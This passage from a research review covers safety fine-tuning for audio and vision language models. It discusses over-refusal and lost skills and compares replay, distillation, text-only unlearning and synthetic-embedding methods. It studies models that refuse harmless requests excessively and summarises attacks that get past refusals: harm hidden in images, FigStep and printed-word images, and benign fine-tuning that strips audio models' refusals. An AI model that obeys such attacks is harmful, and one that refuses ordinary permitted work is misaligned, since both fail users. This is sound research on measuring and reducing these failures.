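OPSA nearly eliminated the average loss of other abilities, though the smallest model still lost 3.7 points. Its 3-point lead over ThinkSafe in reasoning and coding comes largely from HumanEval, the programming test whose scores rose suspiciously after safety training in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. On the two mathematics tests, it led by only 0.9 and 1.5 points. OPSA and ThinkSafe use different loss functions, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from on-policy training. *ThinkSafe* reports that training Qwen3-0.6B on a fixed set of data the model wrote itself made it safer than reinforcement learning did, with comparable reasoning and much less computing time.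 Developers may therefore get much of the benefit by training a model on refusals it wrote itself.

### A habit of stopping early

Every DirectRefusal example contains the same line of reasoning, "I should not answer this question!" Huang and colleagues trained a model on this line 5,000 times, with no requests that called for normal reasoning. The model can lower the loss on such data most quickly by writing the line after every request, without learning which requests are harmful.

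Xie and colleagues found this habit in their 7B model. Before safety training, it answered every harmless prompt in XSTest. After DirectRefusal, it answered only 49.8%, often refusing with the stock line. R1-ACT includes 100 harmless requests among its 959 examples, and the model trained on it answered 81.2%. When trained on only ten of R1-ACT's harmful examples, the model answered 43.8%. Harmless examples seem to teach the model when the stock refusal does not apply.

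There is indirect evidence that safety training can disrupt written-out mathematics without reducing a model's knowledge. When Cai and colleagues trained all of Qwen's attention heads, its scores on two multiple-choice tests barely changed, but its GSM8K score fell from 91.0% to 24.2%. The multiple-choice tests needed only a one-token answer, whereas GSM8K needed a worked solution, so the results are consistent with the model keeping its knowledge but no longer working through problems properly. In Llama, however, the multiple-choice scores also fell, by more than 12 points.

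Skipping the reasoning cannot explain all of the damage from DirectRefusal. As in Huang and colleagues' experiment, the 7B model averaged well below an ordinary Qwen model of the same size (18.5% against 40.2%). Xie and colleagues did not count refusals on the reasoning tests either, so the model may have been refusing mathematics problems.

Short reasoning does not always do this much damage. In Xie and colleagues' printed DirectRefusal example, the rewritten reasoning is still a single line, "For safety, I must not answer this question." Yet training on the rewritten set preserved most of the model's accuracy. Repeating one fixed sentence may do more harm than keeping the reasoning short. But rewriting both varies the wording and brings it closer to the model's own style, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of the habit from that of the distribution gap. Training on 1,000 different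 one-line refusals from another model would help separate them.

The habit can spread because the start of a reply strongly influences the rest. Fu and colleagues used 500 harmful requests to compare Qwen3-0.6B with and without a safety instruction. The two versions differed most in the first ten tokens, especially on openings such as "Sure" and "Here", and the difference faded after about 30. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that, after standard training, a model's performance on a task depends largely on its first few output tokens, and that later training can disrupt those while leaving the deeper representations intact. A safety-tuned model that starts a mathematics answer with the wrong words may therefore fail even if it retains the knowledge needed to solve the problem.

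### Hidden or erased

A skill that fails for this reason is suppressed, not erased, and three kinds of test can help to tell the difference.

- Few-shot prompts put several solved examples before the question and leave the weights alone. If accuracy returns, the weights probably still hold the skill. The same prompt should also go to a model that never had the skill, since the examples may be enough to teach an easy task.
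- Changed prompts add an instruction, or supply the first few words of the answer. A mathematics model that refuses an equation but solves it correctly after "First, isolate x" has not lost its algebra.
- Brief retraining, the recovery test described earlier, needs a comparison. For the Danish recogniser, developers could retrain the damaged LoRA on 100 clips and train a fresh LoRA on the same 100. If the damaged one improves much faster, part of the skill has survived.

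A positive result is more informative than a negative one. Fu and colleagues gave models different safety instructions without changing their weights, and counted how often each instruction turned a harmful answer into a safe one. Among the pairs of model and instruction that they went on to use in training, this happened for 9% to 78% of harmful requests. A researcher who tried only the weakest instruction might have concluded that the model had no safety behaviour to recover.

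Brief retraining can also make a model seem to know more about harm than it does. Xie and colleagues used only ten examples to raise their model's share of safe answers from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. They reason that ten examples cannot teach a model what is harmful, and conclude that training activated knowledge it already had. But these models also refused between 48% and 70% of XSTest's harmless prompts, so much of the apparent recovery could come from indiscriminate refusal, which requires no knowledge of harm.

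The most relevant evidence for speech comes from Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*. They fine-tuned three audio models, Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, on recordings of harmless questions. They froze the audio encoders and adapted the backbone with a LoRA. Before fine-tuning, each model gave harmful answers to fewer than 8% of the spoken requests in AdvBench. Afterwards, the figure ranged from below the original level to 87%.

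To find out what had changed, Roh and colleagues examined the backbone's internal activity in two of the models. They calculated a "refusal direction" by subtracting the average activity for requests that the original model answered from the average for requests that it refused. In the original models, activity along this direction rose sharply in the late layers (about 20 to 26 of 28), but fine-tuning on audio removed most of that rise. Scores on a reasoning test changed much less than safety did, by between −5.3 and +0.7 points across the three models.

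Roh and colleagues then put a short text instruction to refuse harmful requests before the spoken requests. In the fine-tuned models, the rate of harmful answers fell from 24–66% to at most 0.6% on AdvBench, and to 0.4–5.9% on a second set. They conclude that the models still recognised harmful content but had stopped refusing it.

The evidence that refusal was suppressed is good, since a prompt restored it without changing the weights. The evidence that the model can still recognize harmful requests is less direct. A frozen encoder guarantees that the backbone receives the same audio features as before, but the model judges whether a request is harmful in the backbone, which did change. Roh and colleagues tested the prompt only on harmful requests, so some of its effect could come from making the model refuse requests of any kind. For Qwen2.5-Omni, they also had to estimate the refusal direction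 from 519 refused requests and only one answered request.

Developers who want to add safety to a speech model face the opposite problem, in which safety training damages other abilities. The result still implies that freezing the encoder and the projector confines any damage to the backbone and its LoRA. It also gives developers a reason to try a different prompt before concluding that safety training has destroyed a skill.

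A lost speech skill may be harder to recover than refusal. Refusing is one decision, and the original text model learned to make it before anyone added audio. Transcribing Danish requires a correct choice at every word, and part of that ability is stored in a small LoRA trained on a few hours of speech. If safety training overwrites those weights, there may be no other copy for a prompt to reactivate. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues tried to recover the mathematical ability their models lost, so even for reasoning it is unclear how much was suppressed and how much was gone.

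How training in one medium affects behaviour in another also depends on the model's design. Roh and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on typed versions of the same harmless questions. In Audio Flamingo 3, whose projector compresses the audio features, typed questions lowered the rate of harmful answers from 7.7% to 2.1% in one comparison, while spoken ones raised it to 20.2%. In Qwen2.5-Omni, which passes the features to the backbone largely unchanged, typed questions usually did more damage than spoken ones. The effect of text-based safety training on one speech model is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another.

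## What changes when there is little audio or image data?

Safety tuning for a speech or image component takes two kinds of data, and developers are often short of both. They need harmful requests in the right medium to train the model to refuse, and ordinary examples of the skill to help it keep that skill. The Danish recogniser has a few thousand ordinary clips and no harmful ones. It may still need safety tuning, since Roh and colleagues found that even harmless recordings can weaken a model's refusals.

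Harmful text is easy to find, but harmful recordings and pictures cost more because the instruction, the recording or picture, and the answer must all fit together. *SEA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) also reports that developers have to start again with every new medium.

A model fine-tuned on a small, one-sided dataset can also learn to refuse harmless requests. Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, fine-tuned two vision models on VLGuard, the image safety dataset described earlier, and then gave them harmless requests. Without an image, Qwen2-VL-7B refused 18% of the requests and InternVL2.5-8B refused 38%. With a blank white image attached, they refused 42% and 49%, so the models had partly learned to treat the presence of an image as a reason to refuse.

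### Turning harmful text into speech

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, found no audio equivalent of VLGuard, so they made one. They used Google's text-to-speech system to convert questions from BeaverTails, a text dataset covering 14 kinds of harm, into speech in randomly chosen American English voices. They then fine-tuned three generations of Qwen audio models on training sets of 1,400 items each, training a LoRA on the backbone and keeping the audio encoder frozen. Training took about 35 minutes on two data-centre GPUs.

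They compared four supervised recipes:

- **Full answers.** The model learns to reproduce 1,400 complete answers, drawn at random from the part of BeaverTails with safe answers.
- **Contrast pairs.** Each of 700 harmful questions has a harmless twin, which GPT-4-Turbo wrote by changing one to three words. "How do I teach my dog to kill cats?" becomes "How do I teach my dog to befriend cats?" Training covers only the first token of the reply. After a harmful question, that token is "I", as in "I'm sorry". After a harmless one, it is whatever the model would have written anyway.
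- **Unrelated questions.** The harmful questions and the first-token training stay the same, but the harmless questions come from elsewhere in BeaverTails.
- **Late refusals.** The contrast pairs return, but the target for a harmful question can open with up to ten tokens of a harmful answer before it turns into a refusal. The aim is to teach the model to recover from a bad start.

The table gives attack success on spoken questions accompanied by a typed prompt, followed by the over-refusal rate, both in per cent.

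| Recipe | Qwen-Audio | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety tuning | 56.7 / 1.1 | 28.1 / 1.3 | 10.0 / 1.7 |
| Full answers | 24.9 / 0.4 | 19.7 / 0.7 | 34.0 / 0.3 |
| Contrast pairs | 7.6 / 7.8 | 2.6 / 10.1 | 2.2 / 6.2 |
| Unrelated questions | 2.1 / 18.1 | 1.9 / 16.6 | 0.8 / 8.0 |
| Late refusals | 0.3 / 85.5 | 2.5 / 16.7 | 1.9 / 34.2 |

Training on full answers made Qwen2.5-Omni much less safe and made all three models more likely to comply with harmful typed requests. Yang and colleagues blame the lack of safety data suited to audio. The random draw may also have contributed, since it left the number of harmful questions to chance. In a full answer, the token that starts a refusal is only one of dozens the model has to learn.

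The contrast pairs keep the model from learning to refuse based on individual words. If every harmful question contains a word like "kill" and no harmless one does, the model can lower its loss by refusing whenever such a word appears. The two questions in a contrast pair share nearly all their words, so the model has to attend to what the user is asking for. The benefit was largest on Qwen-Audio, where over-refusal was 7.8% with contrast pairs and 18.1% with unrelated questions. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the benefit was only about 2 points.

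Some of that benefit came with reduced safety. Unrelated questions led to lower attack success in all three models, by 5.5 points on Qwen-Audio. I still expect most developers to accept 5.5 points more attack success for 10 points fewer refusals, but that depends on what the product does.

The late-refusal recipe produced an 85.5% over-refusal rate on Qwen-Audio even though it also used contrast pairs. This is possibly because of how its targets begin. The printed example of a harmful target opens with "The first step is" and then breaks off to apologise. Harmless instructions could easily open the same way, so the model may have learned to abandon any step-by-step answer. If so, using openings that never appear in harmless answers might reduce over-refusal.

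*Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) reports that audio models' refusals change with the speaker's emotion, even when the words and the voice stay the same. Training on synthetic speech in a neutral voice may therefore not prepare a model for real callers who are angry or frightened.

### Training the vector behind the first word

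Yang and colleagues also used the contrast pairs in a method that needs no written answers. It acts on the last vector, v, that the backbone computes before choosing the first token of its reply. The output layer has a fixed list of weights, w, for each token in the vocabulary. The score for the token "I" is

score("I") = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The method then has five steps.

1. Play each harmful question with a typed note asking the model to refuse, and record v. Play its harmless twin with an ordinary prompt, and record v again.
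2. Subtract the harmless vector from the harmful one and average the differences over all 700 pairs. The result, Δ, is roughly the shift that turns an answer into a refusal.
3. Multiply each entry of Δ by the matching weight in w. Keep the entries that do most to raise the score for "I" and set the others to zero. This is meant to strip out differences that only reflect the topic of the question.
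4. Give each question a target. For a harmful question, the target is the original model's vector plus Δ. For a harmless one, it is the original vector minus Δ.
5. Train the LoRA to move the model's vectors to their targets.

With q for a question, θ for the weights in training and θ₀ for the original weights, the loss is

L(θ) = Σ ‖v(q) − target(q)‖² + ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The sum runs over all the questions. The second term penalises large changes to the weights, and Yang and colleagues also added it to the four supervised recipes.

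The method suits small datasets because of step 4. Ordinary refusal training pushes harmful questions towards refusal and relies on harmless ones staying where they are. This method also pushes each harmless twin equally hard in the opposite direction. After training, over-refusal was between 2.1% and 2.5% in the three models, an average rise of 0.9 points. Attack success was 7.5% on Qwen-Audio and 2.1% on Qwen2.5-Omni, about the same as with first-token training on contrast pairs. On Qwen2-Audio it was worse, at 5.9% against 2.6% with first-token training.

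These figures are probably slightly too favorable. In step 3, Yang and colleagues kept 51% of entries for two models and 25% for Qwen2-Audio, and they appear to have chosen these shares using the same test results they report. Keeping 51% in Qwen2-Audio would have nearly doubled its over-refusal rate, to 3.9%.

The change in audio skill was measured with AIR-Bench, which scores from 0 to 10 how helpful a model is in conversation about speech.

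| Speech-chat score | Qwen-Audio | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 6.03 | 6.86 | 5.59 |
| First-token training on contrast pairs | 5.56 | 6.83 | 5.24 |
| Vector method | 5.43 | 6.83 | 5.53 |
| Vector method, no weight penalty | 4.66 | 6.76 | 5.51 |

On Qwen-Audio the penalty prevented a little more than half of the loss. On the other two models it changed the score by only 0.07 and 0.02, too little to mean much. On Qwen2-Audio it had more effect on refusals, with an over-refusal rate of 2.1% with the penalty and 9.1% without it. Qwen-Audio began with almost no tendency to refuse spoken requests, so safety tuning had to change it most. That may be why limiting weight changes helped it most, though one model is weak evidence.

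The Danish developers cannot tell from these results how many words their recogniser would get wrong. Yang and colleagues did not test transcription, which can get worse even when a chat score stays steady.

### Text as a substitute

Training the backbone on harmful text instead of audio and images takes fewer resources. This approach seems promising because the same backbone determines whether the model refuses a request in any medium.

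However, safety behavior that a text backbone learned before it was trained on images does not carry over to images on its own. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared 20,531 toxic images with captions describing the same content. The vision models defended against the captions about as well as their original text backbones did, but hardly at all against the images. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) found a similar gap in newer models. Five of the ten models it tested refused more than 90% of openly harmful text requests, but nine of the ten refused less than 26% when the harm was in the image and the question was harmless.

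Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, asked whether more text training *after* vision training would close the gap. They used a technique called unlearning, which pushes a model away from unwanted answers as well as towards better ones. Their loss has three parts:

L = −0.5 × L(harmful answers) + L(refusals) + KL(original model, new model)

The minus sign makes harmful answers less likely as training proceeds. The last part keeps the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary questions. Training updated only a LoRA on the backbone of LLaVA-1.5-7B and used no images. The success rate of attacks that hide the harmful content in the picture fell from 75.7% to 7.5%, and that of a second set of image attacks fell from 37.5% to 1.8%. Accuracy on ordinary questions about images stayed at about 68%. Training took 2.2 hours, compared with about 14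 for methods that used images.

Chakraborty and colleagues' comparison does not quite support their conclusion that images offer no added benefit. The image version of unlearning trained on FigStep, a small set of attacks that all use pictures of printed words. It did badly on other attacks, which still succeeded 28.5% of the time on the first set. With supervised training on a more varied set of image attacks, that figure was 7.9%, almost the same as with text unlearning. The range of harms in the data seems to matter more than the medium, as they also say.

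In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) repeated the text experiment, using the same loss, on three vision models that connect images to the backbone in different ways. Text unlearning reduced the success rate of FigStep attacks to below 5% in all three models, including a drop from 86% to 1% in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

Lee and colleagues had got a very different result. They applied DPO to the vision version of Tulu-2 7B using text preferences only. Average attack success on images moved from 95.4% to 90.8%, whereas preference data with images had brought it down to 14.0%. The text data did almost no harm to visual skill. (The paper gives the average afterwards as 63.4, but its three component scores average 64.9, against 65.2 before.)

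The table puts these results beside two other sets of text-only experiments. Before and after are attack success rates in per cent.

| Study | Model | Text training | Image test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unlearning | Harm hidden in picture | 75.7 | 7.5 |
| Balaji and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unlearning | FigStep | 86 | 1 |
| Ding and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Supervised | FigStep | 50.0 | 3.6 |
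| Ding and colleagues | InternVL2.5-8B | Supervised | FigStep | 38.8 | 30.6 |
| Lu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Supervised | Picture plus printed words | 62.8 | 37.7 |
| Lu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO | Picture plus printed words | 62.8 | 52.8 |
| Lee and colleagues | Tulu-2 7B with vision | DPO | Average of three tests | 95.4 | 90.8 |

### Why the text-only results disagree

The training method explains part of the difference. Lu and colleagues trained LLaVA with supervised training and with DPO, each time on 3,000 text examples from the same source. Supervised training reduced the success of image attacks far more than DPO did. They also tested an audio model, Qwen2-Audio, on harmful phrases spoken after a burst of noise. Supervised text training cut attack success from 34.3% to 16.5%, while the rate after DPO was 35.6%. In a video model, however, the two methods ended within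 a point of each other.

The DPO training in Lee and colleagues' experiment may have been too weak. The model did not learn text safety very well either, as the success rate of text attacks fell only from 64.7% to 40.9%. But that is still a relative fall of more than a third, compared with a twentieth on images, so weak training cannot be the whole explanation.

The way a model combines images and text does not explain the contrast. Lee and colleagues built their Tulu-2 vision model with LLaVA's training data and the same general design, and text unlearning worked very well on LLaVA. The design matters much more when a model unlearns harmful content from images and is then attacked with text. When Balaji and colleagues tested this, InstructBLIP, which compresses each image into 32 vectors, failed to refuse 3% of the time, compared with 40% for LLaVA and 32% for IDEFICS, which feeds image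 information into many layers of the backbone.

A third possibility is that text training only restores safety that the backbone already had. Tulu-2 had been trained only on supervised examples, so it may have had little to restore. But Vicuna, the backbone of LLaVA-1.5, had no safety-focused preference training either, and text training worked on that model. Lee and colleagues avoided running their DPO experiments on LLaMA-2 Chat because its earlier preference training would have made the result harder to interpret. The obvious test would be to train vision models built on both backbones with the same text preferences.

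Safety test results also depend on whether the harm is in the text or the picture. In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used an automatic judge to check four popular image safety tests. In nearly every pair that the judge labelled harmful, the text alone was harmful. A model can pass such a test without using the picture. They therefore created 2,241 pairs in which the question is harmless by itself, such as a request for fast results "with this equipment" beside a picture of drugs and syringes.

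On these pairs, supervised text training raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of safe answers from 6.6% to 14.0%, and training on images and text raised it to 21.3%. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the share rose from 13.8% to 67.4% with text and 78.4% with images. Text lagged behind, as Hu and colleagues stress, but in Qwen2-VL it still produced more than four-fifths of the improvement achieved with images.

Training on text did not help on a harder test that Ding and colleagues used, in which a harmless question is safe to answer with one harmless picture but dangerous with another. After text training, their three models still recognised the dangerous case less than 4% of the time. Training on VLGuard raised this to about 60% in two of the models, but those two models' accuracy on the safe case fell from over 99% to about 64%, mostly because they refused questions with pictures in general.

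A backbone can therefore learn from text to refuse harmful content that it recognises in an image, but not to work out that a harmless question and a harmless picture are dangerous together. One of the tests Chakraborty and colleagues used comes from a collection in which the text alone reveals the harm. This leakage does not explain their result, because their larger reduction was on attacks that hide the harm in the picture.

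When Hu and colleagues applied text unlearning to LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model began repeating itself and scored zero on two vision tests, MME and MM-Vet. The first term of the loss may be the cause. It has no lower bound, because a harmful answer can always be made less likely, so only the other two terms and the length of training limit its effect. A gentler variant of unlearning kept the MME score close to its original level.

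Balaji and colleagues also found a weakness in the safety gains. They wrote new attacks as pictures of printed words, in styles that included role play, several languages and deliberately garbled text. Measured by matching refusal phrases, the text-trained models failed to refuse 58% to 69% of these attacks, although they had resisted FigStep, which also uses printed words. Llama Guard classified only 16% to 39% of the replies as unsafe. The true rate is probably between the two measures, because phrase matching counts nonsense as a successful attack, while Llama Guard missed 74% of the unlearned models' replies that human raters called unsafe.

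Their remedy uses about 50 examples from the missing medium, without training on them, to estimate which parts of the backbone affect both media most. It then restricts unlearning to those parts. Unsafe replies to the printed-word attacks fell to zero according to Llama Guard, but phrase matching showed that LLaVA still failed to refuse 47% of the attacks.

Two recent studies looked for the shared mechanism inside the backbone and tried to use it without retraining. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) measured how a model's activity changes when it refuses harmful text. Adding that change to the model's activity on risky combinations of image and text made refusal more likely, with less effect on harmless inputs. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that refusal directions taken from text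 also work on images. However, images tend to fall on the refusal side whether they are safe or not, which resembles the behavior of the models that refused blank pictures. Subtracting the part that images have in common largely fixed this.

The results for speech are more encouraging than those for images in one respect. A spoken request normally carries its harm in the words, as a typed one does, so the model has less to infer from the combination of inputs. But text training had little effect when Lu and colleagues spoke only the harmful phrase and typed the rest of the request. Supervised text training lowered attack success on Qwen2-Audio from 24.1% to 21.4%.

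### Inventing the missing input

Lu and colleagues designed SEA for cases where there is little audio or image data. It starts with a text safety dataset and makes a synthetic input for each harmful request. The input is a set of vectors like those the encoder would produce. The only requirement is that the model interprets it as the harmful thing in the request, so it doesn't have to look or sound like anything to a person.

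For an audio model, the process starts with the vectors that the encoder outputs for a silent clip. GPT-4o-mini replaces the harmful phrase in a text request with "this activity" or "this product". Gradient descent then adjusts the vectors until the model, when prompted to describe the audio, answers with the harmful phrase. A second prompt, about style, makes the vectors more varied. The model's weights stay frozen throughout this stage. The adjusted vectors, the disguised request and the original safe answer form one training example for ordinary supervised training or DPO.

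Each audio example took about 12 seconds on a single consumer graphics card, so 3,000 would take about ten hours. When asked in different words, the model still named the right content in 97% of cases, but in only 70% for video.

| Qwen2-Audio | Attack success, fully spoken | Attack success, spoken phrase | Speech-chat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 7.7 | 24.1 | 5.47 |
| Text, supervised | 4.8 | 21.4 | 5.58 |
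| SEA, supervised | 2.2 | 1.7 | 4.87 |
| Text, DPO | 4.9 | 18.9 | 5.58 |
| SEA, DPO | 4.6 | 3.2 | 5.57 |

SEA stopped nearly all the attacks that text training had missed. Yang and colleagues' objection that it lowers speech-chat performance applies only to the supervised version. DPO raised the speech-chat score slightly, so Lu and colleagues recommend it. The image results were similar. Supervised SEA lowered LLaVA's MME score from 1486 to 1114, while DPO lowered it only to 1463 but produced a less safe model than the supervised version did.

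Lu and colleagues tested harmful requests and general ability, but did not report over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Their 3,000 text examples included 1,000 harmless ones, which may not be enough to prevent it, given VLGuard's results with the same proportions. Contrast pairs would be easy to add, since the same procedure could make vectors for "befriend cats" as well as "kill cats", but nobody seems to have tried this.

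The Danish developers would also face a problem that these tests do not cover. The optimised vectors represent what the model has already learned. If the recogniser misrecognises a Danish word for a weapon, SEA will produce vectors for the word as the model learned it, and the model may still fail to refuse a real speaker who says it.

### Refusals without harmful examples

In *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) went further and removed all harmful data. They took 2,000 harmless conversations about medical images and replaced one answer in each with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request". They then used LoRA to fine-tune four vision models on these conversations and 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's training data.

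On LLaVA-1.5-7B, attack success fell from 96.4% to 5.6% on MM-SafetyBench and from 100% to 0.2% on FigStep. The model still answered 90.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 92.0% before and 77.2% after training on VLGuard with the same ordinary data. Text safety improved much less: the model refused 82.0% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, up from 75.5%, compared with 96.5% after training on VLGuard.

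Wang and colleagues argue that vision training taught the model to comply with every request that came with an image, because almost none of the training examples contained a refusal, but did not erase its judgement of harm. On their account, training on any refusals would weaken this habit, and the model would then use its old judgement to decide when to refuse. Their best evidence is that, after training on a new set in which 28.6% of the examples were refusals, the model refused nearly all attacks and very few ordinary questions. A model that had learned to refuse at random should have refused about 29% of both.

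These numbers could also mean that the model learned to refuse unfamiliar images, since both the medical images and pictures of printed words look unlike the ordinary examples. Its refusals of harmless requests fit this explanation. It refused 0.1% of requests from LLaVA's own training data but 11.6% of those from MMInstruct, a dataset from another source, and a 13-billion-parameter version refused 14.1% of the MMInstruct requests. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the many requests for image descriptions in the medical data, which is also plausible. Showing the model harmless instructions as pictures of text, such as a bread recipe, would test whether it is judging harm or reacting to unfamiliar images, because a model judging harm would read them out.

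The same experiments show how a lack of ordinary data can hurt a model. For LLaVA-1.5, the 5,000 ordinary examples came from the model's own training set, and its score on the VizWiz vision test rose from 55.1 to 55.9. The training data for two other models, Yi-VL-6B and a newer LLaVA built on Mistral, was not public, so Wang and colleagues used the LLaVA-1.5 examples for them. Their VizWiz scores fell by 18.3 and 9.5 points. Both models also lost points on VizWiz when VLGuard replaced the medical refusals, so those refusals are unlikely to be the main cause. Wang and colleagues suspect the mismatched ordinary data. The Danish developers have the original clips, but 4.2 hours is a small amount of data for rehearsal.

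## Does replaying old data protect the skill?

To use replay, the Danish developers would set aside some of the original clips, called a buffer, and mix them into the safety training. Most published experiments instead replay safety examples while a model learns a new skill, so their results don't apply directly to this case.

### Two ways to use an old example

Supervised replay trains on the stored answer, exactly as ordinary fine-tuning does. Distillation trains the model to reproduce the outputs that an earlier version of itself gave for the same example, whether or not those outputs were right. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, put both into one loss:

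L = CE(new examples) + β · CE(replayed examples) + α · MSE(current logits, earlier logits)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting the next token. Logits are the raw scores a model gives every token before converting them into probabilities, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two sets of logits. Setting α = 0 leaves only supervised replay, and setting β = 0 leaves only distillation. Continual-learning papers call the distillation version dark experience replay.

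Suppose a clip contains the Danish word "hund" (dog), and the recogniser gives it a probability of 0.6, with 0.3 for the similar-sounding "hun" (she). Supervised replay trains the model to raise the probability of "hund" towards 1, while distillation trains it to keep both probabilities where they were. Distillation has no effect at the first step of safety training, when the model still matches its earlier version, and starts to correct the model only after the safety examples have changed it.

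### Replaying safety while learning skills

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado adapted two chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, to three tasks in sequence: generating Python code, summarising German text and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples. They trained a new LoRA for each task and merged it into the weights before starting the next.

The training data for every task in the replay runs included the same 500 safety examples. Of these, 350 were harmful requests paired with refusals, and 150 were harmless requests worded like attacks and paired with helpful answers. The set included only requests that the original model already handled correctly. The 500 examples are 9% of the data, but the loss averages new and replayed examples separately within each batch, so a replayed example can count for several times as much as a new one.

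The table shows the models' results after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders. Attack success is measured on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. The "hard" prompts are 500 harmless requests from OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. All figures are percentages.

| Replay signal | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: XSTest refused | Mistral: hard refused | Llama: attack success | Llama: XSTest refused | Llama: hard refused |
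|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| No replay | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Supervised | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| Distillation | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

Supervised replay made Mistral far safer than it was at the start, but the model then refused two thirds of the hard harmless prompts. Distillation left each model close to its starting point, so Mistral still gave harmful answers to nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the hard harmless prompts.

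Combining the signals worked best on Llama, where XSTest refusals fell from 24.9% to 10.5% with almost no loss of safety. On Mistral, the combination raised attack success by 6 points, and over-refusal on the hard prompts stayed above 60%.

None of this showed up in the scores on the three tasks, which were about the same for a model that refuses 4% of hard harmless prompts and one that refuses 66%. For example, Mistral's code score, which measures similarity to the reference code, rose from 9.8 before training to between 53.2 and 54.1, with or without replay.

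Replay also made the order of the tasks matter much less. Without it, attacks on Llama after all three tasks succeeded 19.6% to 52.1% of the time across the six possible orders, with the highest rate when the science questions came last. With both signals, the range was 0.8% to 2.1%. The difference between the signals held across three random seeds, and a single run on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

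Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also looked at each model's refusal direction. In Mistral, distillation barely moved it (cosine 0.976 with the original), while supervised replay rotated it considerably (0.718) and produced the safer model. In Llama, removing the direction eliminated 71% of refusals after distillation but only 6% after supervised replay. Supervised replay may therefore have built a new way of refusing instead of protecting the old one. However, the researchers tested only one layer, and the remaining refusals might depend on another direction or layer.

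The composition of the buffer also mattered. In two task orders on Mistral, using both signals, changing the split of harmful and harmless requests from 70:30 to 50:50 lowered refusals of hard prompts from 58.8% to 48.0% in one order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in the other. Attack success rose from 8.3% to 13.8% and from 6.7% to 7.9%, respectively. Because the buffer stayed at 500 examples, the new split also had 100 fewer refusals to learn from, so either the ratio or the number of refusals could explain the result.

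Alssum and colleagues got much safer models from distillation. They first safety-trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it on mathematics, sentiment classification or code while distilling from the safety-trained version on a few hundred stored safety examples. Attack success ended at 0.5% to 0.7%, compared with 66.0% after fine-tuning on mathematics without replay. The distilled models' rates are far below Mistral's 46.7%, as one would expect if distillation simply copies the earlier model, since theirs had just been trained to refuse.

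Their replay slightly slowed learning of the new task. Accuracy on the mathematics problems was 22.0% with replay and 24.8% without it, and the code score fell by about 2 points. They also tried Refresh Learning, a replay method that makes the model partly unlearn before each training step. It cut attack success to 0.2% or less but lowered sentiment accuracy by 8 points.

### What carries over to skill replay

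The Danish developers need the reverse of these experiments, with refusals as the new examples and speech clips in the replay buffer. The loss function is the same with the roles exchanged, but the table above doesn't show how large the effect would be.

Distillation should still preserve the earlier model's behaviour, including its mistakes. If the recogniser confuses "hund" with "hun" before safety tuning, distillation will help preserve that error, which is acceptable when the aim is to avoid losses. The earlier model has to be the recogniser as it was just before safety tuning, because distilling from the original Qwen backbone would pull the model away from Danish speech.

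Supervised replay could in principle improve the transcripts, but the dataset is small, and more passes over it may teach the recogniser to memorise the transcripts. The recogniser has already trained on these clips, and larger LoRAs overfitted them in preliminary runs. Distillation looks safer for this buffer because its targets also include the probabilities the model gave to wrong words, so each clip carries more information and is less likely to make the recogniser overconfident. This argument is based on the form of the loss and needs to be tested on speech.

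The buffer's contents need to be chosen carefully for the same reason. If they include harmful spoken instructions that the recogniser used to obey, distillation will preserve the obedience that safety tuning is meant to remove.

A buffer of ordinary clips may also do little to reduce over-refusal. Clips about weather and football can teach the model to keep transcribing those topics, but developers worry about refusals of harmless speech that sounds dangerous. Even with 150 harmless requests worded like attacks in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's buffer, Mistral still refused most of the hard prompts.

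### Mixing ordinary data into safety training

There is some direct evidence for this direction, beyond the joint training of vision and safety and the VLGuard mixture described earlier.

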